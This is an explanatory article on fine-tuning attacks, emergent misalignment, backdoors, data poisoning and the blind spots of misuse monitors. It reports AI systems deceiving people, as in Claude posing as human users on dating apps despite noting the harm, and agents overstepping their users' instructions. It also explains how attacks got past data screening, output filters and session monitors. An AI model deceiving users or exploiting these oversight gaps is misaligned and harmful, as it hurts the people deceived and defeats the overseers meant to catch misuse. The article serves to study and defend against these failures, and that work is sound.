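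The type of training may matter here too, with reinforcement learning this time the safer option. Cho, Song and colleagues report in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that supervised training on ordinary tasks tends to erode safety, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards maintains it. This is compatible with Microsoft's result, because the rewards for such tasks don't favour answering harmful requests.

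### Why so little training is enough

Fine-tuning on a handful of examples can undo extensive safety training. Researchers usually give some combination of three reasons: refusal is a small change made late in training, the model still has the abilities needed to produce a harmful answer, and nothing in the new training rewards it for continuing to refuse.

The evidence is strongest that models keep their abilities when fine-tuning removes their refusals. Lermen and colleagues' model kept its general knowledge, and the reinforcement learning attacks got detailed answers from models without showing them examples of such answers.

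The claim that refusal is a small change fits findings from inside models, where a few opening words or one direction in the activations can determine whether a model refuses. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) test the claim more directly in *No, of Course I Can!*. They found that earlier fine-tuning attacks mostly changed the first several tokens of the reply, and that a defender could block these attacks by having an unaltered model write those tokens. This is good causal evidence that shallow refusal made the earlier attacks easy. But they also built an attack that changes more of the reply and gets past this defence, so attackers don't depend on refusal being shallow.

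Kabir and Tiganj's attempts at repair support the same conclusion. Restoring the original refusal direction brought refusals back well in models that had lost only that direction, partly after reinforcement training, and hardly at all after supervised training. Supervised training had evidently changed more than one small feature, even if changing one would have been enough to remove refusals.

The remaining reason follows from the training objective. The loss in supervised fine-tuning covers only the new examples. If none of them contains a refusal, the model can forget how to refuse without any increase in the loss. This is true by construction and needs no experiment, but it only explains why training *may* remove refusals. To see whether it will, consider one small gradient step on an example (x, y). The log-probability of a refusal r to some harmful request h changes by approximately

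η · ∇log p(r | h) · ∇log p(y | x)

where η is the learning rate and the product between the two gradients is a dot product. If the gradients are at right angles, refusal stays as it was. If they point in opposing directions, learning the example weakens it. Ordinary examples may have gradients nearly unrelated to refusal, which would explain why Alpaca had so little effect on some newer models.

Wang and colleagues tested a related idea, that the risk depends on how far training moves a model from refusing to answering, whether or not the text is harmful. They prepared four harmless datasets with identical answers that differed in the size of this shift. As the shift grew, average harmfulness on prohibited requests rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. A large shift was not always enough, since in some variants the model learned only a narrow exception and kept refusing harmful requests.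 Each of these results comes from a single training run on one model, but the steady increase is hard to explain by the content of the data, since all of it was harmless.

They also compared the changes in the weights and suggest that the harmless-looking data moved the model partly in the same direction as openly harmful data. The evidence for this is weak. Across all the weights examined, the change was far more similar to the change from ordinary training (a cosine similarity of 0.62) than to the change from harmful training (0.14 and 0.30). The similarity to harmful training stood out only in the 5% of weights the researchers had selected for differing most from ordinary training, and it was slight even there.

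Other explanations have been tested less. Qi and colleagues suggested that models forget their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with it. Huang and colleagues found that as the share of harmful data grew, the model did worse on its original safety examples and its internal activations drifted further from their starting point. Both changes are consistent with forgetting, but they could also be side effects of whatever removed the refusals.

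### Prompt attacks and weight attacks

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that the stronger a jailbreak was as a prompt, the more effective a fine-tuning attack built around it was. Both kinds of attack seem to exploit the same weak points in a model's safety training. An earlier report from the project, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), hypothesised that fine-tuning built around a jailbreak works on one weak point repeatedly instead of spreading its effect. If so, defences against one kind of attack might help against the other, though the connection between the attacks does not prove that.

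*Jailbreak-Tuning* also reports that more recent models appear to be getting more vulnerable to these attacks. This can be consistent with the small newer models having come through ordinary training unharmed. A more capable model also learns more efficiently from an attacker's data, so it can become easier to damage deliberately even as accidental damage becomes less likely.

### How fine-tuning services check their customers

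An attacker who uses a fine-tuning service may have to get past the provider's data screening, its tests of the finished model and its usual filters. Redoing the safety training after every job would be more thorough, but Huang and colleagues explain that providers usually don't consider it, because it costs too much to do for each customer and may undo some of the customer's fine-tuning.

Early screening missed most openly harmful data. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Two other tools flagged between 4% and 27%. OpenAI's actual checks on fine-tuning data stopped none of the attacks. When given the usage policy and a scoring guide, GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the worst score, so better screening was feasible even then. By early 2025, screening varied by provider. Murphy and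 colleagues found that Google's service did not block harmful data before training, while Anthropic's rejected some data that OpenAI's accepted.

Even an accurate classifier of harmful content does not solve the problem of fine-tuning data that weakens refusals but contains nothing harmful. GPT-4 flagged none of the harmless-looking examples from 2023. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged 0.0% of the data designed to weaken refusals, compared with 0.6% of the ordinary dataset. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) likewise reports that benign examples can remove refusals. For some models, however, early tests suggested that LoRA could not remove refusals with such examples, so the researchers updated all the weights instead. A service that offers only LoRA may therefore have some protection against this kind of data, although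 Lermen and colleagues' results show that LoRA is enough to remove refusals when the data is openly harmful.

Screening checks training examples individually, but the harm comes from what the model learns from all of them together. It also requires the provider to read customers' data, which may be confidential. Screening is harder still for reinforcement fine-tuning, because the customer uploads no answers and the provider can inspect only the requests and the scoring method.

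The published attacks on commercial services have succeeded at high rates despite such checks. Murphy and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune in February 2025, as well as an open-weight model from DeepSeek. Before training, all four refused almost every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. After training, every score exceeded 80%. The researchers also read samples of the answers, which was necessary because one version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% even though it had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much worse.

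Kazdan and colleagues reported that their deeper attack had success rates of 57% on GPT-4o and 72% on Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid them a $2,000 bug bounty, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability. These success rates and Murphy and colleagues' scores measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which attack was stronger.

These results all come from models well behind the best of late 2026, and providers may have changed their checks since. Providers still offer some form of fine-tuning, and the range of services has widened. In January 2024, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as offering fine-tuning or planning to. In a security conference paper from November 2026, Feng and colleagues name reinforcement fine-tuning services from OpenAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines, a younger AI company.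 The published attacks on commercial services described here used supervised examples, so they provide little evidence about how well the reinforcement services are protected.

Testing the fine-tuned model addresses the weakness of data screening because it measures the result of training directly. It should catch a model that has openly stopped refusing, whatever data caused the change. It is less reliable if the model has stopped refusing only on subjects the test leaves out, or if the attacker has planted a hidden trigger. A provider also can't rely on a single test done before customers start training. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that examining a model's answers to questions cannot certify how it will behave after further updates, and that an evaluator must study the weights, the training procedure or the updated model.

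Output filters, which check the model's replies, are another obstacle for attackers. Murphy and colleagues thought that even a simple filter would have stopped the attacks they used on commercial models, and they criticised the companies for not having one. However, Kazdan and colleagues' attack produced harmful replies that evaded output filters.

None of these checks apply to an open-weight model. *Illusory Safety* therefore recommends that developers evaluate every model outsiders can fine-tune as if it had no refusals, by testing its full abilities before adding safety training and again after serious attempts to remove that training.

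## Fine-tuning that changes wider behaviour or plants a hidden trigger

Fine-tuning that only removes a model's refusals leaves its replies to ordinary questions much the same. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour more widely, so that the model gives dangerous advice or hostile opinions when nobody has asked for anything harmful. It can also plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model behave in a chosen way whenever a particular cue, the trigger, appears in the input.

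| Change | Openly harmful request | Ordinary question | Input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost refusals | Complies | Normal answer | No trigger needed |
| Wider change in conduct | May still refuse | Sometimes a harmful or hostile answer | No trigger needed |
| Backdoor | Refuses | Normal answer | The planted behaviour |

Li and colleagues, in their survey of fine-tuning security, classify a change by whether some condition in the input controls it. They point out that these categories can overlap, because one attack can plant a backdoor and also shift the model's general safety behaviour. Triggers can be secret words, but researchers have also used long templates, topics, and cues that carry over from one language to another.

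### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the broader effect by accident and named it emergent misalignment. They described it in 2025 and published a journal version in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the journal version, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned replies to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some replies proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave bad or violent advice.

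*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets. One paired the same coding requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because it taught the model to write the same flawed code as the original dataset did. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for teaching material gives the assistant an innocent reason to write such code, whereas inserting flaws unasked implies malice.

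The rate of misaligned replies varied widely between models. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) puts it at up to about 50% in newer and more capable ones. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among open-weight models, the insecure code had the strongest effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but only 6% of that model's replies were misaligned and a third were incoherent. The same code did not cause misalignment in the ordinary chat model of the same size.

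### Replications

Turner and colleagues got a much stronger effect by replacing the code with bad advice on one subject (medicine, personal finance or extreme sports). Between 18% and 39% of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model's replies to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and fewer than 1% were incoherent. The effect appeared in all nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tried, including one with half a billion parameters, but it was much weaker in the Gemma models. Updating all the weights worked as well as LoRA, so the effect is not a by-product of LoRA's restricted updates. Even a rank-1 LoRA correction, the smallest possible, made 9.5% to 21.5% of a 14-billion-parameter model's replies misaligned.

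The effect also appears in a larger open model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned replies from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Becoming broadly misaligned after training on bad advice is a different change from losing refusals in a fine-tuning attack, even if one dataset can cause both. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before the training on bad advice, it had a few narrow faults but no general misalignment. Afterwards, it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained version was after the same training.

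The OpenAI team also produced the effect by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the model can't have copied the wider misconduct from its fine-tuning text. The researchers took this to suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents.

### Persona features

To find out what that might be, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad data and picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most on 44 test questions. They then steered the model by adding each feature's direction to its activations or subtracting it, much as other researchers had done with the refusal direction.

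Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. The researchers called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature, because in ordinary text it activates most strongly on the speech of morally questionable characters. It also activates on role-play jailbreaks. Pushing the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it misaligned, and pushing the misaligned versions away from it made them behave better. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

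Their explanation is that a model learns in pre-training to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning can make bad answers more probable by strengthening a malicious character, but this also strengthens the character's other behaviour, which then shows up on unrelated questions. Consistent with this, reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or a similar role.

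Later work supports parts of this account. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had become *less* active. Restoring the strongest of them, which is most active where the assistant's reply begins, cut misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Suppressing such features in the original model usually had little effect, so they seem to protect against misalignment, but losing them doesn't seem to be enough to cause it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by steering with them. When they searched a million web documents for text matching the features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

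Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced the effect to attention heads in three versions of a three-billion-parameter model, each trained on a different kind of bad advice. Three heads ranked among the five most important in all three versions. Replacing the output of each version's top five heads with that of the original model changed the rate of misaligned replies as follows:

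| Bad advice on | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The comparison with random heads makes this good causal evidence for a shared mechanism, at least in one small model. But the test used only nine questions, and the three kinds of training data were very similar in form.

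### Rival explanations

The shared mechanism may not extend much beyond models trained on similar data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several models trained on different data. The directions from medical and financial advice were close (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice model's own direction lowered its misaligned replies from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from it raised them to 15.3%.

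They propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which weakens with distance from the training data. Their measure of distance for a question x is

distance(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

where h(x) is the activation that the question produces in the model *before* fine-tuning, and μ is the average activation for the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with how harmful the replies became after training. Nearby questions, in other words, got the worst answers. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which probably makes the relation look tighter than it would be for single questions. Still, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict which questions would go wrong.

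Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that the models haven't acquired a general evil persona. When they instead told unaltered models to act evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged close to zero. But it ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so the average makes the contrast look clearer than it is.

The two explanations may also be compatible. A blog post, *persona corruption and role miscasting*, separates two things that fine-tuning could change. If r stands for the roles a model can play, one can write

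P(bad reply | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(bad reply | r, x)

Fine-tuning might make every role behave worse, which raises the last factor, or it might make a bad role appear in more situations, which raises P(r | x). In the second case, we would expect the bad role to appear most often on questions that resemble the training data, and the distance measure detects this pattern. The distance results do count against the idea that a single persona takes over everywhere.

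Some misaligned models don't describe themselves as misaligned, which is a further difficulty for the simple persona account. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models that gave harmful answers also rated themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems.

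Low rates of misalignment are hard to interpret under any of these theories. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one fixed set of replies and got rates between 3.7% and 12.9%, depending on the judge model and the cut-off. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5% to 5.9% of its coherent replies then counted as misaligned. The 6% rate in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after training on insecure code is therefore weak evidence of an effect specific to malicious data. The rates of 20% to 40% in other models are too high to explain this way.

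### Misalignment that depends on context

A test that uses only unrelated questions can miss misalignment that is strongest on prompts resembling the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked for answers to the same questions in a format that resembled code, the rate was 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1.

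The same thing happened with the original control condition. After training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 looked normal on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar educational framing. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. The teaching purpose may therefore have limited where misalignment appeared in GPT-4.1 without preventing it.

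Training a misaligned model on good examples can remove most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 200 such examples brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 and got near-zero misalignment on the standard questions, but ten times as much, 0.41%, with the coding format. These models behave somewhat like backdoored ones, although nobody chose the trigger.

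### Deliberate backdoors

An attacker who wants a backdoor must either have some influence over the training data or persuade people to use a model that already contains one. The attacker wants the backdoor to work reliably when the trigger is present and have no effect when it is absent, even if the input contains something that looks similar.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known study of whether safety training removes backdoors. The researchers trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for instance by inserting vulnerabilities into code, and then applied the usual safety methods of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors survived, and were more likely to survive in larger models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the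 bad behaviour better. The study used models from 2023, and the researchers planted the backdoors after pre-training.

Backdoor attacks don't work equally well on all models. Li and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in one language did not transfer to other languages at all in models with one to four billion parameters, although earlier work had reported nearly perfect transfer in larger models. Attacks that edit the weights directly also had less effect on recent open models than on older ones.

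### Poisoning at scale

Developers collect most pre-training text from the public web, where attackers can also publish documents. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models harder to poison. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

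With 100 documents the backdoor failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model they came to

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

of the training data. If the number needed stays constant as models grow, poisoning gets easier with scale, because a larger collection of text gives an attacker more places to insert the same few documents. The experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, well short of today's leading models.

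The trigger made these models produce nonsense text rather than comply with harmful requests. The researchers measured its success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises when text becomes incoherent. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably nonsensical, and the increase in the poisoned models exceeded 200. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because it appears in a base model straight away, whereas a trigger that switches off refusals has no visible effect until the model has learned to refuse.

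Souly, Rando and colleagues tested harmful compliance only by poisoning the fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data for the Llama model increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

A more worrying attack would plant a trigger in pre-training that causes harmful compliance and survives all later safety training. The 2025 experiments did not test this combination, and the researchers describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive later training as inconclusive. In one study they cite, triggers that made models produce nonsense text persisted through supervised and preference training in models of up to seven billion parameters. But in the 2025 experiments, a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter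 model switch from English to German slowly lost its effect as the model trained on more clean text. The result on document numbers therefore shows that a simple backdoor takes few documents to plant, but it doesn't establish that a dangerous one would reach a finished product.

### What ordinary testing can establish

Testing with harmful requests can reveal lost refusals but may miss emergent misalignment. The expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that a model with this misalignment can still refuse explicitly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to benign ones. Testers also have to ask ordinary, open-ended questions and sample many answers to each.

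A clean result on those questions is weak evidence about how the model answers others. The usual test has eight questions. If a model gives 100 independent answers to each and none is misaligned, the true average rate on those eight questions is probably below about 0.5%. That bound does not apply to the same questions in a different format. In GPT-4o, the share of misaligned answers went from almost none to a quarter depending on the format. A developer who knows what went into the training data can at least write test questions that resemble it.

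That approach fails against a deliberate backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. A model can give millions of clean answers without the trigger and still misbehave every time it appears. Testing inputs that resemble the trigger doesn't help either. In the 2025 poisoning study, the fine-tuned models kept refusing when the input contained only something similar to the trigger. They also scored about as well on standard ability tests as models trained without poisoned data.

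Examining a model's internal activity may reveal misalignment earlier than testing its replies. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the ordinary test still found no misaligned replies. The feature also correctly separated the aligned from the misaligned models they examined. But the researchers had found it by studying misbehaviour they already knew about, and they had the original model for comparison. Someone who downloads a model with an unknown backdoor may have neither advantage.

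## Why monitors of tool calls and sessions miss these attacks

No test before release can cover everything a model will do in use, so providers also monitor the actions it requests and the sessions it takes part in. These monitors catch plenty of misuse. But there is a reason to expect them to miss many jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and it applies even to a monitor that rarely makes mistakes:

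1. A monitor judges recorded events, such as messages and requested actions.
2. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks act on a model's disposition to respond, meaning how likely it is to comply with each request it might get. A jailbreak exploits a disposition the model already has, and fine-tuning gives it a new one.
3. A disposition leaves no record until some input brings it out.
4. A monitor can therefore notice the attack only when the disposition produces a recognisable event in the data the monitor receives.

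The argument is weaker for jailbreaks than for fine-tuning attacks, because a monitor that receives prompts may recognise a familiar jailbreak before the model answers. After a fine-tuning attack, the user can ask plainly, without a jailbreak prompt. Some monitors also use a model's activations, such as the classifiers for cyber abuse that OpenAI added with GPT-5.6. These may pick up signs that are missing from the text, but they still measure how the model processes one particular input, so they can't detect a disposition that no input has brought out.

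The conclusion contains three conditions, which one can write as a product:

P(alarm) = P(event occurs) × P(monitor receives it | it occurs) × P(monitor recognises it | it receives it)

A test that gives a monitor complete harmful transcripts measures only how often the monitor recognises harmful events it receives. If a monitor receives half of all harmful events and recognises 90% of those, it catches 45% of the total.

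### Five cases

| Case | Tool-call monitor receives | Session monitor receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm delivered as text | Nothing | The whole exchange | What the user does with the text |
| Actions that look ordinary one by one | Each action, perhaps with the user's messages | All the actions in the session | The real purpose that connects them |
| A task spread over sessions or accounts | The actions in each part | One part at a time | The other parts and the link between them |
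| A changed model whose trigger has not appeared | Normal actions | Normal sessions | Any instance of the planted behaviour |
| An open-weight copy run elsewhere | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

A session monitor receives the text a model writes, which may be enough to catch instructions for a weapon. It is much less useful when the harm depends on how someone uses the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was deceiving its customers for money. In a few sampled cases, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but the model still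 replied in character. A monitor that received the reasoning would have had some evidence of the harm in those cases.

The best-documented case of an attack using ordinary-looking actions is an espionage campaign from September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. The group's software divided each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and its operators claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A genuine security test involves many of the same actions but has the network owner's consent, which a monitor can't determine from the actions alone.

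Counting suspicious techniques doesn't reliably catch these attacks either. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned against a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The espionage group got the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it had an AI agent chain the steps together with little human involvement.

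Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a tool-call monitor that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving something, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. The monitor mainly judges whether the user authorised the action. This is a sensible way to stop an overeager agent from deleting a customer's files. But a malicious user has authorised the harmful actions, so this kind of monitor can work as designed while someone misuses the model. Protecting other people from the user requires a monitor with different rules.

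Spreading a task over several sessions also removes context that a session monitor needs. In the espionage campaign, the group's own software kept track of each attack and pooled the results of many sessions. A similar problem arises on a small scale in auto mode when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instruction appears where a user message would, so the work looks fully authorised to a monitor of the second agent. Anthropic addresses this by also running a check when the work is delegated, but it can't do so when a customer's software divides the work outside Anthropic's systems.

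Monitoring accounts instead of sessions can also miss attacks. Anthropic describes a political hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model. The provider's records would have attributed that activity to the keys' legitimate owners. Certain business services keep no copies of what customers send, so that content never enters the provider's records. One platform for biology researchers in countries that Anthropic does not serve used another company's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that malicious users increasingly combine several models. Each provider then receives only part of the task, and the most suspicious part may have gone to another provider.

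A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears, so monitors have nothing to detect before then. If the trigger appears in one session in ten million, a provider that monitors a million sessions has only about a 10% chance of recording it. When the trigger does appear, a monitor is as likely as usual to recognise the resulting behaviour, and it is more likely to recognise a mass deletion than a subtle flaw in code. A model that has only lost its refusals is easier to catch, because it gives a harmful answer to the first harmful request.

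A provider cannot monitor an open-weight model that someone runs on their own machine, and a person who wants to misuse the model will leave out any other safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A developer that learns of misuse also cannot withdraw the copies, whereas OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it hosted the model.

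### Rare misuse and false alarms

Even when a malicious session does produce a recognisable event, the alarm can get lost among false ones. Take an invented example in which ten of a million sessions are malicious. A session monitor catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The number of alarms is

10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009

and only nine of them are real. An investigator who opens one at random has less than a 1% chance of finding misuse, although the monitor is right about 99.9% of all sessions. Catching all ten malicious sessions would barely help, since ten of 1,010 alarms would then be real. The false-alarm rate matters far more. It would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 111,000 before half of the alarms were real.

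One remedy is to run every alarm through a second, slower check. If that check kept 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, investigators would have about 58 alarms to read, eight of them real. But the share of malicious sessions caught would fall from 90% to 81%. Anthropic measured the same trade-off in auto mode. The quick first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. Adding a second stage, which reasons about each flagged action, cut this to 0.4%. But the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

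The false alarm rate a provider can accept depends on what each alarm triggers. In auto mode, a wrongly blocked action usually means one retry, so a rate of 0.4% is tolerable. The same rate would be far too high if every alarm led to a ban.

Grouping alarms by account can help much more than a second check. Suppose every account in the example has ten sessions and all the malicious sessions belong to one account. That account will raise about nine alarms. An innocent account has about a one in eight million chance of raising three or more, so among 100,000 accounts there will probably be none that do. An investigator who looks only at accounts with three or more alarms would find the attacker almost immediately.

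This calculation overstates the advantage because it assumes that false alarms are independent, when a legitimate security tester could set off the same monitor every day. The advantage disappears if the attacker uses ten accounts for one session each, unless the provider can link the accounts.

### What providers do catch

Providers' own reports show that monitors can still catch some of these attacks. Anthropic eventually detected the espionage campaign because of its sustained activity, even though the group had divided its work into tasks that looked harmless. At its peak, the group's software made several requests per second, far faster than a person could work. Dividing an attack into many small tasks therefore hides the purpose of each task but can create an unusual volume of them. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them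 and notified the affected organisations. Detection came too late to prevent a handful of confirmed break-ins.

Investigating a single blocked request can also uncover the platform behind it. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The block alone didn't show where the request came from, but investigators followed up and found the platform, which served dozens of researchers and was routing to a competitor the requests that Claude was likely to refuse.

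Malicious users sometimes write down what they are doing. A group that bought equipment for Russian government and defence customers used Claude for price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". The group also had Claude write briefings that openly described a way around European trade controls. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts in an influence operation that asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. A session monitor is much more likely to detect misuse from documents like these than from the routine work around them.

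Reviewers who compare accounts can use evidence that no session contains. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news websites to one operator partly through their shared hosting. It also uses account metadata to find networks of fake accounts, some with thousands of members. In another review, it examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. OpenAI (2025) tied accounts developing malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups after the accounts' users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

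Some of these discoveries began with outside information rather than a monitor. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside intelligence partners and public sources, as well as detection tools, among the ways the company finds misuse. Anthropic identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a research group that tracks the Wagner mercenary organisation. The person running the operation had been producing daily radio and news content that mostly looked like the work of a local journalist.

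Judging how much an operation depended on AI also takes outside evidence. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre in Latin America whose Russian operators used ChatGPT. Much of the material it published was apparently original work by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. Even a complete record of the operators' sessions would not have shown the employees' work.

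Detection also has to lead to a response, usually a ban. In *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch doubts that bans are effective because users can open other accounts. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. The operator of the biology platform used new identities to regain access within days of the May ban. But each return takes the attacker time and gives investigators more material, and Anthropic learned more about how the platform worked from the later activity.

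Providers are now trying to automate more of this wider review. OpenAI says it made the safeguards for its Astra model better at using context from more than one conversation. Guru and colleagues describe work on signals for long chains of autonomous steps, which the standard catalogue of techniques doesn't cover. Neither source gives a figure for how much more misuse these changes catch.

### How much do monitors miss?

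Nobody outside the providers can reliably estimate what share of malicious sessions a monitor misses (its miss rate), and the providers may not know either. The calculation requires the total number of malicious sessions, but misuse reports cover only those that were caught. The 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study could be nearly all the malicious accounts or a small fraction of them. Trends are also ambiguous, because detection can change over time. The share of those accounts rated at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study year to 56.1% in the second, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

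The miss rates that do exist come from tests on known cases:

| Monitor | Test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent monitor (2025) | One set of misuse tests | 16% |
| Claude Code auto mode, first published results | 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode, first published results | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode (August 2026) | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
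| Claude Code auto mode (August 2026) | Synthetic attacks by an outside testing firm | 7%, down from 12% |

Only the OpenAI figure in the table, which AI Lab Watch reports as 84% success, concerns users seeking dangerous answers. The others measure how well a monitor protects users from their own agent. The 17% figure is based on so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

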